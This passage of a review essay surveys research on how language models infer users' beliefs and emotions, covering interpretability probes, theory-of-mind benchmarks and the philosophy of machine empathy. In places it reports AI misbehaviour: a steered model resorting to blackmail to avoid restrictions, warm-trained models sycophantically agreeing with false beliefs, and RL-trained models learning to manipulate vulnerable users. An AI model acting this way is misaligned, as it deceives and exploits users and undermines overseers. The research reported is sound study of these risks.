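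The experiments are also simple in other ways. Sahin and colleagues' questions have only two plausible answers, so the signal might point to a stored location or might only make the model favour the older option. The models in their study and in Steele and colleagues' are far smaller than today's leading systems, though selected analyses gave similar results in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. In all these studies, the models answered immediately. Writing out their reasoning first might change how much they depend on these circuits.

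### When the ability appears during training

Developers of some open models publish copies saved at different stages of training. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, used these copies to find out when in training models begin to pass false-belief tests. They measured the models' answers rather than their internal activity. In one story, David leaves wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge. The models had to complete a sentence such as "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the".

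Success required both a large model and a lot of training. The Pythia models, which had trained on about 300 billion tokens, stayed at chance even with 12 billion parameters. So did the smallest OLMo 2 model, with 1 billion parameters, after 4 trillion tokens. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, late in training. Steele and colleagues found a similar size threshold on their own task. Models with about 3 billion parameters failed or gave answers that depended on the order of the sentences, while those with 7 billion succeeded.

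The ability was fragile when it appeared. Averaged over its initial training, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model was right about false beliefs 68 per cent of the time when the sentence contained "thinks" and 30 per cent without it. The effect was reversed for true beliefs, which the model got right 50 per cent of the time with "thinks" and 78 per cent without it. The model apparently treated the word as a sign that somebody was mistaken. It even favoured the garage when the sentence began "Marta thinks", although Marta had moved the wine herself. Perhaps words such as "thinks" trigger something like Steele and colleagues' belief router whether or not the character is mistaken, but neither study tested this.

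The model developed in a partly sensible order, learning to report where the wine was at the start and end of the story before it learned to predict where David would look. Yet it could not reliably say who had put the wine in the garage, and tended to name Marta. Rivière and colleagues call this incoherent, because David knows about the garage from having put the wine there. The model may therefore have reached some correct answers without the orderly links between characters and objects that Prakash and colleagues found in larger models. Further training on instructions and preferred answers improved its predictions about false beliefs when "thinks" was absent, but the word still affected its predictions.

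### From appraisals to emotions

A similar question is whether a model infers emotions from appraisals or directly from the words. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025) investigated this in ten open models, using 6,800 descriptions of events whose writers had reported their own emotions and appraisals. It analysed only the cases in which a model's answer matched the writer's.

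Probes could identify the emotion by the middle layers, and their accuracy improved little after that. In the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, accuracy levelled off at layer 10 of 16. The researchers also used patching, copying the output of attention heads from one description to another. When they copied from the middle layers, the model often gave the first description's emotion as its answer to the second. Copying from the early or final layers did not have this effect.

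Tak and colleagues then trained probes for the appraisals and used the resulting directions to steer the smallest model. Its answers changed as appraisal theory predicts. The model answered "anger" more often when they strengthened the direction for "someone else was responsible" and "guilt" more often when they weakened it. When they increased pleasantness, it answered "joy" and "pride" more often.

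But the results do not prove that the model derives emotions from appraisals. In its earlier layers, the directions for appraisals partly overlap with those for emotions, so adding the direction for "someone else was responsible" may directly add some "anger". Tak and colleagues acknowledge that the appraisals might only be correlated with the emotions, or might even result from them. The steering also worked only near the middle of the network, and the researchers tested it on a model with just 1 billion parameters.

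### Whose emotion the model represents

A chatbot's internal representation of fear could concern a character in a story, the user or the chatbot itself. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) examined all three in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model than those in most of this research.

Researchers had a model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. They averaged the model's activity for each emotion, then subtracted the average across all emotions to get a direction, or "emotion vector", for each emotion. The main differences between these vectors corresponded to valence and activation.

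The vectors responded to situations as well as emotional words. In two otherwise identical messages, a user claimed to feel great after taking Tylenol. The vector for "terrified" was more active when the dose was a dangerous 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000.

If a text says that one character is calm and another is not, then mentions the calm character again, the vector for calm becomes active again in the later layers. The model seems to retrieve the emotion when it becomes relevant, much as it retrieves a belief in a lookback.

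*The user and the assistant.* Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages in which the user's emotion should differ from the reply's. In one, a user dismisses weeks of sharp chest pains as nothing to worry about. The emotion vectors' activity at the end of the user's message was almost unrelated to their activity just before the reply (r = 0.11). Activity just before the reply also correlated more strongly with the reply's emotional tone (r = 0.87) than activity at the end of the message did (r = 0.59). Just before the reply, the vectors apparently reflect the model's upcoming answer more than the user's feelings.

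Steering with these vectors changes how the assistant behaves. When the model chose between activities, adding the "blissful" vector to one raised its rating enough to turn an even choice into a preference of roughly 77 to 23. In a test where an AI system could use blackmail to avoid restrictions, adding the "desperate" vector made an early version of the model resort to blackmail more often. Sofroniew and colleagues call such patterns "functional emotions" and stress that they do not imply that the model experiences emotion. They also found no evidence of a lasting emotional state in the model's internal activity, where the vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the next few words.

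### The model's internal picture of the user

To distinguish the two speakers' emotions, Sofroniew and colleagues used invented dialogues in which the user and the assistant felt differently. They found one set of directions for the emotions of whoever was speaking and another, almost unrelated set for the emotions of the other speaker. Neither set was specific to the user or the assistant, and the directions were very similar when the researchers replaced the two with "Person 1" and "Person 2".

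While writing a reply, the model therefore represents the user's emotion separately from the emotion on its own side of the conversation. This representation appears to come from general mechanisms for dialogue, just as belief tracking seems to draw on general mechanisms for handling outdated information. The directions for the other speaker's emotion also seem to include how the current speaker might react, so they don't represent only what the user feels.

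The Tylenol example shows how easily someone could misread this activity. The user said they felt great, and nothing suggested they were afraid. A developer who took the "terrified" vector as a measure of the user's feelings would wrongly conclude that the user was terrified, even though the model had correctly detected the danger.

Sofroniew and colleagues also tried to build a probe for emotions that a speaker feels but does not show. Choosing among 15 emotions, the probe picked the right one 76 per cent of the time when characters hid their feelings and 39 per cent when they talked about something neutral, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing. But when the researchers ran it on a large collection of ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most strongly had little emotional content, so it had probably learned peculiarities of the invented dialogues. The model may still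 keep a lasting representation of the user's mood in a form that such a probe can't detect, or it may reconstruct the mood from earlier parts of the conversation when needed.

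## Using a model of the user to choose a reply

A chatbot that has worked out what a user thinks and feels still has to do something with that knowledge. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, describe the process as two steps:

1. *Infer the user's mental state:* z ~ P(z | D, T)
2. *Choose a reply:* u ~ π(u | D, T, z)

Here D is the dialogue so far, T is the task, z is the user's mental state and u is the reply. P assigns a probability to each mental state the user might be in, and the system draws one of them. The policy, π, then assigns a probability to each possible reply. Because the policy depends on the dialogue and the task as well as the mental state, a system can infer the state correctly and still base its reply only on what the user said.

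The request from the student with the deleted thesis can go wrong at either step:

| What the chatbot infers | What it replies | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She knows she can restore the files but wants more time | A polite email requesting an extension | The inference about her belief |
| She wrongly thinks the files are gone, and she is frightened | Sympathy, then the same email | The reply ignores her mistake |
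| She wrongly thinks the files are gone, and she is frightened | A lecture on backups, with the restore instructions at the end | The reply ignores her fear |
| She wrongly thinks the files are gone, but she is calm | Bare restore instructions | The inference about her feelings |

The first two rows end in the same unnecessary email, so a developer who saw only the email couldn't tell whether to improve the system's inferences or its use of them. A good reply can also be ambiguous, since a fixed rule about lost files could produce it without a model of the user.

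The system also has to allow for doubt about its inference when it chooses a reply. In the earlier calculation, the probability that the student thinks her files are gone was 82.5 per cent. A system that draws a single state, as in the formula, would treat her as knowing they are not gone 17.5 per cent of the time. A system that weighed each reply against all the possible states would always mention the restore option, because telling her something she already knows wastes only a few seconds, but she could lose months of work if it is left out.

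### Predicting a partner and still playing badly

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that most theory-of-mind tests for language models are "broken" because they examine only prediction. The researchers call this literal theory of mind and distinguish it from functional theory of mind, the ability to respond rationally to how others behave. Psychologists can usually assume that a person who predicts a partner's next move will act on the prediction, but Riemer and colleagues show that this assumption fails for language models.

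They had models play simple games for 100 rounds and measured three things:

- *Accuracy:* how often the model correctly predicted its partner's move.
- *Actual regret:* the average of r* − r over all rounds, where r is the model's reward and r* is the reward for the best possible play against that partner.
- *Regret from following the predictions:* the same average for an imaginary player who always makes the best response to the model's predictions.

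If a model acted on its predictions, the two regrets would be about equal. The first experiment used rock-paper-scissors, with a partner that made the same move every time. A win earned 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so a player who always won would have a regret of 0 and one who chose at random would have an average regret of 1.

| Player | Accuracy | Regret from following the predictions | Actual regret |
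|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program with a table of past moves | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |

In rock-paper-scissors, Llama 2 70B almost always predicted its opponent's next move correctly but played little better than chance. Models like it chose the three moves about equally often, which is the safest strategy against an unknown opponent but misses easy wins against one who always plays rock.

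Riemer and colleagues told a newer model, Llama 3 70B, what its partner was about to do, but its regret was still 0.24, three times that of the simple program. They attribute this to the model's difficulty reasoning over a long record of moves and rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, the model played much better when the prompt contained only the record of moves or only the table of rewards.

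A small reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1 was a partial exception. Against a partner who always made the same move in rock-paper-scissors, its regret was 0.07, as low as the simple program's, although it predicted only 64 per cent of the partner's moves correctly. Against a partner who responded to its moves in the prisoner's dilemma, it predicted 89 per cent of moves correctly but had a regret of 4.8, compared with 0.25 for the program. Accurate prediction was therefore neither necessary for good play nor enough to ensure it.

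All of these models are old, and GPT-5 did adapt to its opponents in Sohail and colleagues' games. But the gap may persist in harder tasks. *ToMAS* (2026) cites work in which leading models could report a partner's beliefs but scored 0 per cent on the hardest tasks that required coordinating with that partner in a simulated household. A review, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), connects the problem to a wider "knowing-doing gap" in these systems.

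Games make functional ability easy to measure because every move has a known reward. *DialToM* (2026) applies the distinction to conversation by testing whether a model can use people's mental states to forecast how their dialogue will continue. Forecasting doesn't require the model to help anyone, so researchers have to examine its replies to find out whether mentalising improves the help it gives.

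### Four methods and nine tasks

Gong and colleagues did this by taking four published methods for improving theory of mind and adapting them to conversation. The first two change only the instructions in the prompt, while the others train the model further:

- *Foresee and reflect.* The model considers what the user needs but hasn't said, anticipates follow-up questions and decides what to add to its answer.
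- *Perspective taking.* The model estimates what the user knows, wants and may have misunderstood, and then fits its answer to that.
- *Supervised fine-tuning.* The model trains on belief stories with sample answers. The researchers replaced the main character's name with "I", so that the stories resembled messages from a user.
- *Reinforcement learning.* The model attempts similar stories and receives rewards based on its answers.

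They applied all four to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and the first three to GPT-4o, whose fine-tuning service did not allow the fourth. The models held simulated conversations on nine tasks. Seven were "goal-oriented": physics, moral reasoning, coding, document editing and three levels of mathematics. The other two, mental health counselling and emotional support, were "experience-oriented". The table gives overall scores, with asterisks marking statistically significant differences from the unmodified model.

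| | Mathematics, physics and moral reasoning | Counselling | Emotional support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, unmodified | 83.2% | 7.37 | 7.36 |
| Foresee and reflect | 83.4% | 7.58* | 7.54* |
| Perspective taking | 82.6% | 7.58* | 7.42* |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 83.3% | 7.40 | 7.47* |
| Llama-3.1-8B, unmodified | 71.4% | 7.37 | 7.45 |
| Foresee and reflect | 71.0% | 7.39 | 7.50 |
| Perspective taking | 69.9% | 7.49* | 7.53* |
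| Supervised fine-tuning | 69.6% | 7.36 | 7.39* |
| Reinforcement learning | 70.8% | 7.38 | 7.39* |

No method produced a significant gain on any goal-oriented task. The only significant change was a drop in Llama's physics score, from 74.8 to 68.2 per cent, after fine-tuning. The closest to a gain was in moral reasoning, where the foresee-and-reflect prompt raised GPT-4o's score from 76.2 to 80.5 per cent, just short of significance. In document editing, none of the modified versions of Llama matched the original. But the coding and editing tests had only 100 items each, so they could have missed small effects.

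On the experience-oriented tasks, most of the methods helped GPT-4o a little, and the foresee-and-reflect prompt improved almost every quality that the researchers scored, including listening, empathy and clarity. Perspective taking helped Llama on both tasks, but the two kinds of training lowered its scores for ethical conduct by between 0.16 and 0.40 points. Reinforcement learning improved Llama's listening in the same conversations, so a model can sound more attentive while giving worse support.

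### What users noticed

Gong and colleagues also recruited 100 people, half for each model. Each chose a topic that mattered to them, such as a breakup, a job crisis or trouble sleeping, and exchanged three rounds of messages. In every round they ranked anonymous replies from the different versions of the model, and the conversation continued from the reply they liked best.

The average ranks were very close. For GPT-4o, they ranged from 2.43 for perspective taking to 2.56 for fine-tuning (1 is best, 4 is worst), and the unmodified model averaged 2.53. Kendall's W measures how much people's rankings agree, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). It was 0.015 for GPT-4o and 0.004 for Llama, and neither value differed significantly from 0. The study had enough participants to detect a W of about 0.10, so it is good evidence against a clear shared preference but doesn't rule out a slight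 one.

Gong and colleagues suggest that the improvements were too small for users to notice. Participants also wanted different things. Some liked to have their feelings acknowledged before they received advice, while others found this long-winded and preferred a list of things to do. The unmodified GPT-4o came first for breakups, perspective taking for sleep problems and fine-tuning for job crises, though few people chose some of the topics. If a method pleases half of the users and annoys the rest, it will seem to have no benefit on average. The design may also have hidden some benefits, because every version continued from the same winning reply, so a version that understood the user slightly better each time could not build on that over a whole conversation.

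In the comments, one participant complained that the models "just jump into solutions" and should "ask questions like a computer tech would". Others received generic advice they had already tried. Several found it "overkill" when a model urged them to seek professional help just because they mentioned feeling down. The first two complaints concern what the user knows or has done, and the third concerns what the user feels and wants. In each case, the model failed either to mentalise or to use what it had inferred, and the added methods did not reliably prevent this.

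### What this means for the claim that machines need the ability

The case for building mentalising into machines depends on the assumption that a system with more of it will be easier to deal with. Gong and colleagues' results count against one version of this assumption, that a model which improves on belief stories will also improve as an assistant. They are much weaker evidence that an assistant can do without mentalising, because the study compared models that already had some of the ability with the same models after a little more was added.

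In some cases the methods may have added almost nothing. On one set of belief stories, the three methods raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 49 per cent to between 51 and 52 per cent. On another, perspective taking slightly lowered the scores of both models. After reinforcement learning, Llama's score on that second set rose from 61 to 81 per cent, but it did not improve overall on any group of conversations. It may have learned to answer a particular type of question, or it may have become better at inferring beliefs without becoming better at using them.

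The choice of tasks also matters, because the answer to a physics question is the same whatever the user believes. Mentalising can help only with explaining the answer or interpreting an unclear question. None of the nine tasks was designed around users who, like the student, ask for the wrong thing.

Both models also date from 2024. Newer models reason before they answer, and may use the same instructions better or need them less.

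A more direct way to test whether a model needs to reason about users' beliefs would be to remove that ability rather than improve it. Steele and colleagues removed the circuits that small open models use to answer questions about beliefs. Researchers could have a model altered this way talk to mistaken users and check whether its help gets worse while its knowledge of the subject stays the same.

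### Where researchers have found benefits

Some methods improve the inference step by much more. Qian, Liu and Ji (2026), in *UserHarness*, have a language model work within a strict procedure instead of answering freely. The procedure goes through a story event by event and, for each character:

1. records what the character could see or hear,
2. updates the character's beliefs using only that information,
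3. works out what the character would do, given those beliefs and the character's goal, and
4. updates the facts to reflect the action.

The system then rejects any answer that would require a character to know something they never observed. Averaged over five sets of stories, this raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 73 to 96 per cent and Llama-3.1-8B's from 51 to 92 per cent. Accuracy fell when Qian and colleagues let the models overrule the procedure, partly because the models rejected many correct conclusions.

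UserHarness has not yet been shown to make a better assistant. Its "users" are characters in stories, and the system answers questions about them rather than replying to them. Hand-written rules with no language model averaged 76 per cent across the five sets of questions and got every question right on one of them, though the researchers had refined those rules on the test questions, without seeing the answers. Qian and colleagues warn that some of these tests may therefore overstate models' theory of mind. Unlike these stories, a conversation has no narrator to list what the user has seen. The student doesn't say whether she has opened the storage service's website, so a chatbot would have to guess or ask.

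Research on teams comes closer to live use. Westby and Riedl (2023), in *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams*, built an agent that infers what each team member thinks from the team's messages. They found that the agent could generate interventions that would improve the team's performance, but their data came from 145 people in 29 teams with no AI member. Zhang, Wang and Zhang (2024) put people and AI agents on the same team. They found that theory of mind in the agent did not significantly improve the team's performance but did make people feel better understood. This resembles the split that Gong and colleagues found between getting things done and emotional support.

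#### When the user does the mentalising

The user's own mentalising may matter more at present. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who answered questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. People got 55.5 per cent right alone. After adjusting for question difficulty, they improved by about 24 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with Llama, even though Llama alone got only 39 per cent right.

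Some people gained far more from the AI than others, and skill at the questions explained only part of the difference. Riedl and Weidmann had language models rate each person's messages for signs that the person was considering what the AI knew and adapting the message accordingly. People with higher ratings did better with the AI, but the ratings did not reliably predict how well they did alone. People also tended to get better answers from the AI on questions where they did this more than usual. General talent or long experience with chatbots can't easily explain that, since neither changes from one question to the next.

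The evidence is only correlational. A clear, detailed message may produce a better answer whether or not its writer thought about the AI's knowledge. Riedl and Weidmann controlled for the length, readability and spelling of messages, but these are rough measures of clarity. The ratings are also hard to verify, because individual human raters agreed poorly about which messages showed mentalising.

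The questions come from the same collection that Gong and colleagues used for mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. On such questions, extra mentalising by the machine made no reliable difference, while mentalising by the user was associated with better results. Riedl and Weidmann suggest that people currently adapt to the AI but it does not adapt to them. Their evidence is indirect, since they infer this from each person's benefit being fairly uniform across questions, and they used the same two old AI models. They propose training models to respond to what users know and think, instead of only making them more accurate on their own.

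### Judging whether a reply is empathic

Emotional support has no correct answer, so someone has to judge the replies. Developers often use a language model for this because it is fast and cheap. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, tested how reliable these judgements are. Three experts, a group of online workers and three language models rated 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another tried to help. They used four rating schemes with 21 questions in all.

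Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. The median was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.60 between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The online workers were less reliable. But agreement varied widely between questions, even among the experts:

| Question about the reply | Median agreement between experts |
|---|---|
| How much practical advice did it give? | 0.77 |
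| Did it explore the other person's experiences and feelings? | 0.76 |
| Did it encourage the person to say more? | 0.69 |
| Did it use paraphrase to show understanding? | 0.43 |
| Did it communicate an understanding of the person's experiences and feelings? | 0.29 |

The model tended to agree with the experts where the experts agreed with each other. A model can reliably identify questions and advice because they are visible in the text. Judging whether a reply shows understanding is closer to mentalising, and even the experts don't agree on this enough to provide a firm standard for evaluating a model.

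Agreement between onlookers also doesn't show whether the person with the problem felt understood. Kumar and colleagues cite several studies in which people rated language models' replies as more empathic or compassionate than humans' replies. These ratings show that models write convincing support, but in Quan and colleagues' study of a companion app, how understood users felt was almost unrelated to how accurately the model had estimated their emotions.

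Ratings also depend on who people think wrote the reply. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak distinguished between who wrote a message and who people believed wrote it. Messages written by AI made people feel more heard than messages written by humans, but people felt less heard when they believed that a message came from AI. The label doesn't change the words, so it must affect something other than the quality of the inference, perhaps because people value the effort and concern behind a message and doubt that a machine has either. A blind comparison therefore overstates how much comfort a chatbot will give to users who know what it is, and a labelled one may understate how well its replies fit them.

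### When warmth costs accuracy

A reply can suit a user's feelings and still be wrong. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models, including GPT-4o, on conversations in which they had rewritten the assistant's answers in a warmer style, aiming to keep the content unchanged. They then tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

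The warm models made more errors on all four. The average increase was 7.4 percentage points, although the paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30. What the user said about themselves changed the size of the gap between the warm and original models:

| The user's message | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| A question only | 7.4 points |
| A question with an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
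| A question with a false belief | 11 points |
| A question with an emotion and a false belief | 12.1 points |

In one example, a user says that they are feeling down and that they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees. Researchers call such agreement sycophancy. The warm model responds to both the sadness and the belief, so its error is in choosing a reply, not in reading the user. The student is also upset and mistaken, and a warm model might console her for losing a thesis that she could restore in five minutes.

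To check that warmth was responsible, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with answers in a cold, direct style. The cold models did about as well as the original models or better. Nearly all the warm models kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the training had not damaged their general abilities.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute this explanation. They trained three small models on a larger set of similar conversations, and also trained a version on the original answers, which had no particular tone. This version's scores often fell as much as the warm version's, or more. The DeepSeek model's score on mathematics problems, for instance, fell from 82 to 55 per cent with the original answers and to 59 per cent with warm ones. Shi and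 colleagues conclude that the main cause is a mismatch between casual conversations and factual tests.

Their later experiment suggests that tone still matters for honesty. They wrote two sets of training examples that resembled the tests, with the same questions but different answers. The answers in one set were all warm, while those in the other were direct for mathematics, professional for medicine, warm for emotional support, and firm when a user pressed for agreement. One test measured whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure.

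| Honesty under pressure | Before training | Warm throughout | Tone adapted to the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 55% | 62% |

Uniform warmth lowered honesty in all three models, and adapting the tone reduced or reversed the loss. The adapted answers also taught the models to stand firm, so the change in tone may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the two research groups disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. A model can avoid much of the loss of honesty that comes with constant warmth if it is warm only when the situation calls for it, and judging that requires mentalising.

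Instructions alone seem to do little to reduce sycophancy. Shi and colleagues tried eight prompts, including one that warned against sycophancy, and GPT-4o-mini still gave the sycophantic answer at least 89 per cent of the time. A model can also be agreeable without a warm persona. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), an assistant with no special instructions matched the user's stated opinion on 72 to 80 per cent of survey questions. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) compared 13 open models and found that agreeable personas increased sycophancy much more in some than in others.

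Knowing more about a user can make a system more sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites a finding by Jain and colleagues that models agree with users more when given earlier conversations or a stored profile. A sycophantic system can only flatter opinions it has detected, so better inference gives it more to agree with. Agreement may then earn higher ratings. *CompanionBench* (2026) found that the most common failure of AI companions was offering warmth instead of substance, and argues that both training on people's preferences and tests with a single overall score encourage this.

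### Using feelings against the user

Sycophancy is usually a by-product of training, but somebody could also design a system to exploit what it infers about users. In Gong and colleagues' formula, the policy chooses a reply to suit the user's mental state, but the formula doesn't specify whose interests the reply serves. Suppose that the student's chatbot belongs to a company that sells data recovery. It correctly infers that she is frightened and doesn't know about the thirty days, so it offers her an expensive emergency service and doesn't mention the free option. Both the inference and the choice of reply have worked, and the manipulation is effective because the inference is accurate.

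Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, the preprint of the warmth study, warn that bad actors could use empathetic systems to exploit vulnerable people, but they did not test this. Williams, Carroll and colleagues provide some experimental evidence in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), where they used reinforcement learning to train models to win positive feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while treating everyone else properly. Nobody had told the models to do this. Real users may be harder to tell apart, but the result shows why checking a sample of ordinary conversations could miss such manipulation.

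A system that only predicts people cannot mislead anyone until it, or someone using it, acts on the predictions. Riemer and colleagues therefore see a second reason to measure functional theory of mind, which is to find out how far a system can exploit the people it deals with. They will want it to adapt to them when it is working for them, but not when its interests conflict with theirs.

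## Whether passing the tests amounts to having the ability

Even if a chatbot handles cases like the student's deleted thesis well, whether it mentalises depends on what one requires for having the ability. Philosophers and scientists have defended four standards: reliable behaviour, the right internal process, behaviour that is best explained by the ability, and simulation or felt experience.

### Reliable behaviour

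By the simplest standard, a system has the ability if it reliably behaves as though it does in varied cases. Alan Turing applied this standard to thinking in 1950, when he proposed judging machines by their conversation. His best argument was that people have no other way to judge each other, since nobody can observe another person's thoughts. Anyone who demands more than good answers from a machine should therefore, to be consistent, doubt that other people think.

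The main objection is that a system can pass the tests without having the ability they are meant to measure. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a given length. It would talk as well as a person, but only by looking up its replies. Nobody could build it, because there are far too many possible conversations. But GPT-3.5 showed a milder form of the problem when it passed standard false-belief stories and failed Ullman's altered versions.

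A defender of the standard can fairly reply that these were failures of behaviour, which more varied tests exposed. But this makes the standard hard to apply, because nobody can say in advance how much variety is enough.

### The right internal process

Other researchers hold that passing the tests shows the ability only if the right kind of process produces the answers. Ullman, for example, argues that a test can be valid for children but not for machines. The best argument for this view is that two systems can give identical answers on every test so far and differ on the next one, and knowing how each system produces its answers helps predict which will fail.

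The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives an example of two processes that produce the same result. An ordinary person pictures a yellow banana by reusing the visual mechanism they see with. An imaginary character called Rosanna-the-Super-Reasoner pictures the same banana by working out the image from her detailed knowledge of vision. We can't distinguish the two processes by the image alone.

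It is hard to decide which process is the right one because psychologists disagree about how people mentalise. According to theory-theory, people apply a body of knowledge about how minds work, much as a scientist applies a theory. According to simulation theory, they use their own minds as a model of someone else's. Until this is settled, it is hard to justify concluding that a machine lacks the ability because it works differently from people.

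What the standard requires also depends on its level of detail. The encyclopedia uses David Marr's three levels of explanation: what task a system performs, what procedure it follows, and what physical parts carry out the procedure. Requiring the same parts would exclude every computer by definition, while requiring only the same task would be no different from the behavioural standard. The most reasonable version would require a similar procedure, in which the system represents what a person believes separately from the facts and uses that representation to reach its answer.

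### The best explanation

Daniel Dennett thought it was a mistake to ask what a system "really" believes. People often predict a thing's behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts rationally on them, which he called taking the intentional stance. Stephen Stich's *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) explains that, for Dennett, any object whose behaviour can be usefully predicted this way is an intentional system. Dennett held that some computers qualify, whether or not they are conscious.

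Dennett's best argument is that predictions based on beliefs and desires pick up real patterns that a complete physical description leaves out. He imagined Martians who could predict everything on Earth from the movements of particles. A human overhears a woman on the telephone and predicts that her husband will be home within the hour, with his boss and a bottle of wine. The Martians reach the same prediction only after an immense calculation. In the passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett writes that the human's success would seem "marvelous and inexplicable" to anyone who did not know about beliefs and desires.

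The test for a chatbot is whether "it has noticed that the user is mistaken" predicts its replies better than a simpler description does. GPT-3.5 failed this test on stories about transparent bags, where "it expects stories to end in the usual way" predicted its answers better than "it tracks what Sam believes". o3-mini attributed false beliefs to characters who had true ones, so "it assumes that people are mistaken" was often the better description.

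Critics find Dennett's approach too generous because it implies that a thermostat wants the room to be warm and that Block's lookup machine would understand people. Dennett accepted the thermostat as a very simple case and saw only a difference of degree between it and a person. This will not satisfy someone who thinks mentalising is either present or absent, but the uneven test results fit fairly well with the view that it is a matter of degree.

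### Simulation and felt experience

Alvin Goldman, a leading simulation theorist, held that people typically read minds by recreating the other person's state in themselves. To predict a chess opponent's move, a player:

1. imagines having the opponent's beliefs and goals,
2. lets their own decision-making work on these, and
3. attributes the resulting decision to the opponent.

The same method would work for the student's fear. A friend could imagine losing her own thesis two days before the deadline, notice how that feels, and attribute the feeling to the student. On one definition in the encyclopedia, a mental state simulates another person's if it resembles that state and comes from reusing the mechanism that normally produces such states. Picturing a banana that someone else sees meets this definition, but Rosanna's calculated image doesn't, because she did not reuse her visual mechanism.

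One advantage of simulation is that people need little general knowledge of psychology, because they can use their own minds instead. Goldman also relied on evidence that people who have lost the normal ability to produce fear, disgust or anger have trouble recognising that same emotion in faces. But recognising an emotion may not depend on being able to produce every part of it. Gentry, in *Constructing Embodied Emotion with Language*, revisits a dispute about whether people with Moebius syndrome, a facial paralysis present from birth, can recognise expressions they have never been able to make. If they can, recognition does not require making the expression.

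A larger problem with using simulation theory as a standard for machines is that it is a theory of how people mentalise. Even if it is correct, it does not show that this is the only way to mentalise.

#### The case against machine empathy

Some critics defend a requirement of felt or engaged emotion for empathy in particular. Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, accept that AI may become very good at recognising emotions. Their argument concerns doctors, nurses and therapists:

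1. Clinical empathy means imagining what a particular moment feels like to a particular patient, guided by emotional resonance with that patient.
2. Resonance depends on biological emotions and on attention that someone directs towards the patient out of a wish to help.
3. AI has neither, and can only apply representations and rules to a case.
4. AI therefore cannot empathise, however accurate it becomes.

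Better hardware would not help, because the obstacle is one of principle. They say their argument does not depend on "qualia", the felt qualities of experience. The patient needs to feel something, but "the provider of empathy needs no qualitative states" of any special kind. Even a conscious computer would fail their standard if it lacked the social and emotional engagement behind human attention.

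They also disagree with the view that people understand others by analogy with themselves. Following Ludwig Wittgenstein, they point out that nobody concludes "I am sad" from noticing that their own head is hanging. People therefore have no stock of matched feelings and expressions that they could use to infer what others feel. In their view, empathy is an experience that comes over a person.

Montemayor and colleagues cite practical evidence that patients disclose more, follow treatment better and cope better with bad news when they sense that a doctor is emotionally attuned to them. But this evidence is about what patients perceive, and a machine might give them the same impression. Montemayor's group replies that the machine would either be deceiving patients or, if they knew it was a machine, would probably not give them the same benefits. The group concludes that empathic AI is either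 impossible or unethical.

The weakest step in their argument is the claim that an AI could help people only by accident, because it has no intention to help. When training rewards helpful replies, the system's help is no more accidental than a guide dog's. They could answer that the intention belongs to the developers. That would count against saying that the system *cares*, but not against saying that it makes inferences about the patient.

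#### Whether cost and attitude matter

The psychologist Anat Perry bases her argument on what empathy is worth to the person who receives it. *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (Perry, 2023) gives two reasons why machine empathy falls short. First, people who know that a machine wrote the words cannot sense that anyone shares their pain. Second, human empathy means something partly because it is limited and takes effort, so giving it to someone shows that they matter. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* (Rubin, Arnon and colleagues, 2024), which Perry co-wrote, adds that a chatbot gives up nothing when it replies and would respond with similar enthusiasm to anybody.

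Later experiments support the claim about value. BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025) describes nine studies by Perry and others in which more than 6,000 participants found identical replies more supportive and caring when they believed a human had written them.

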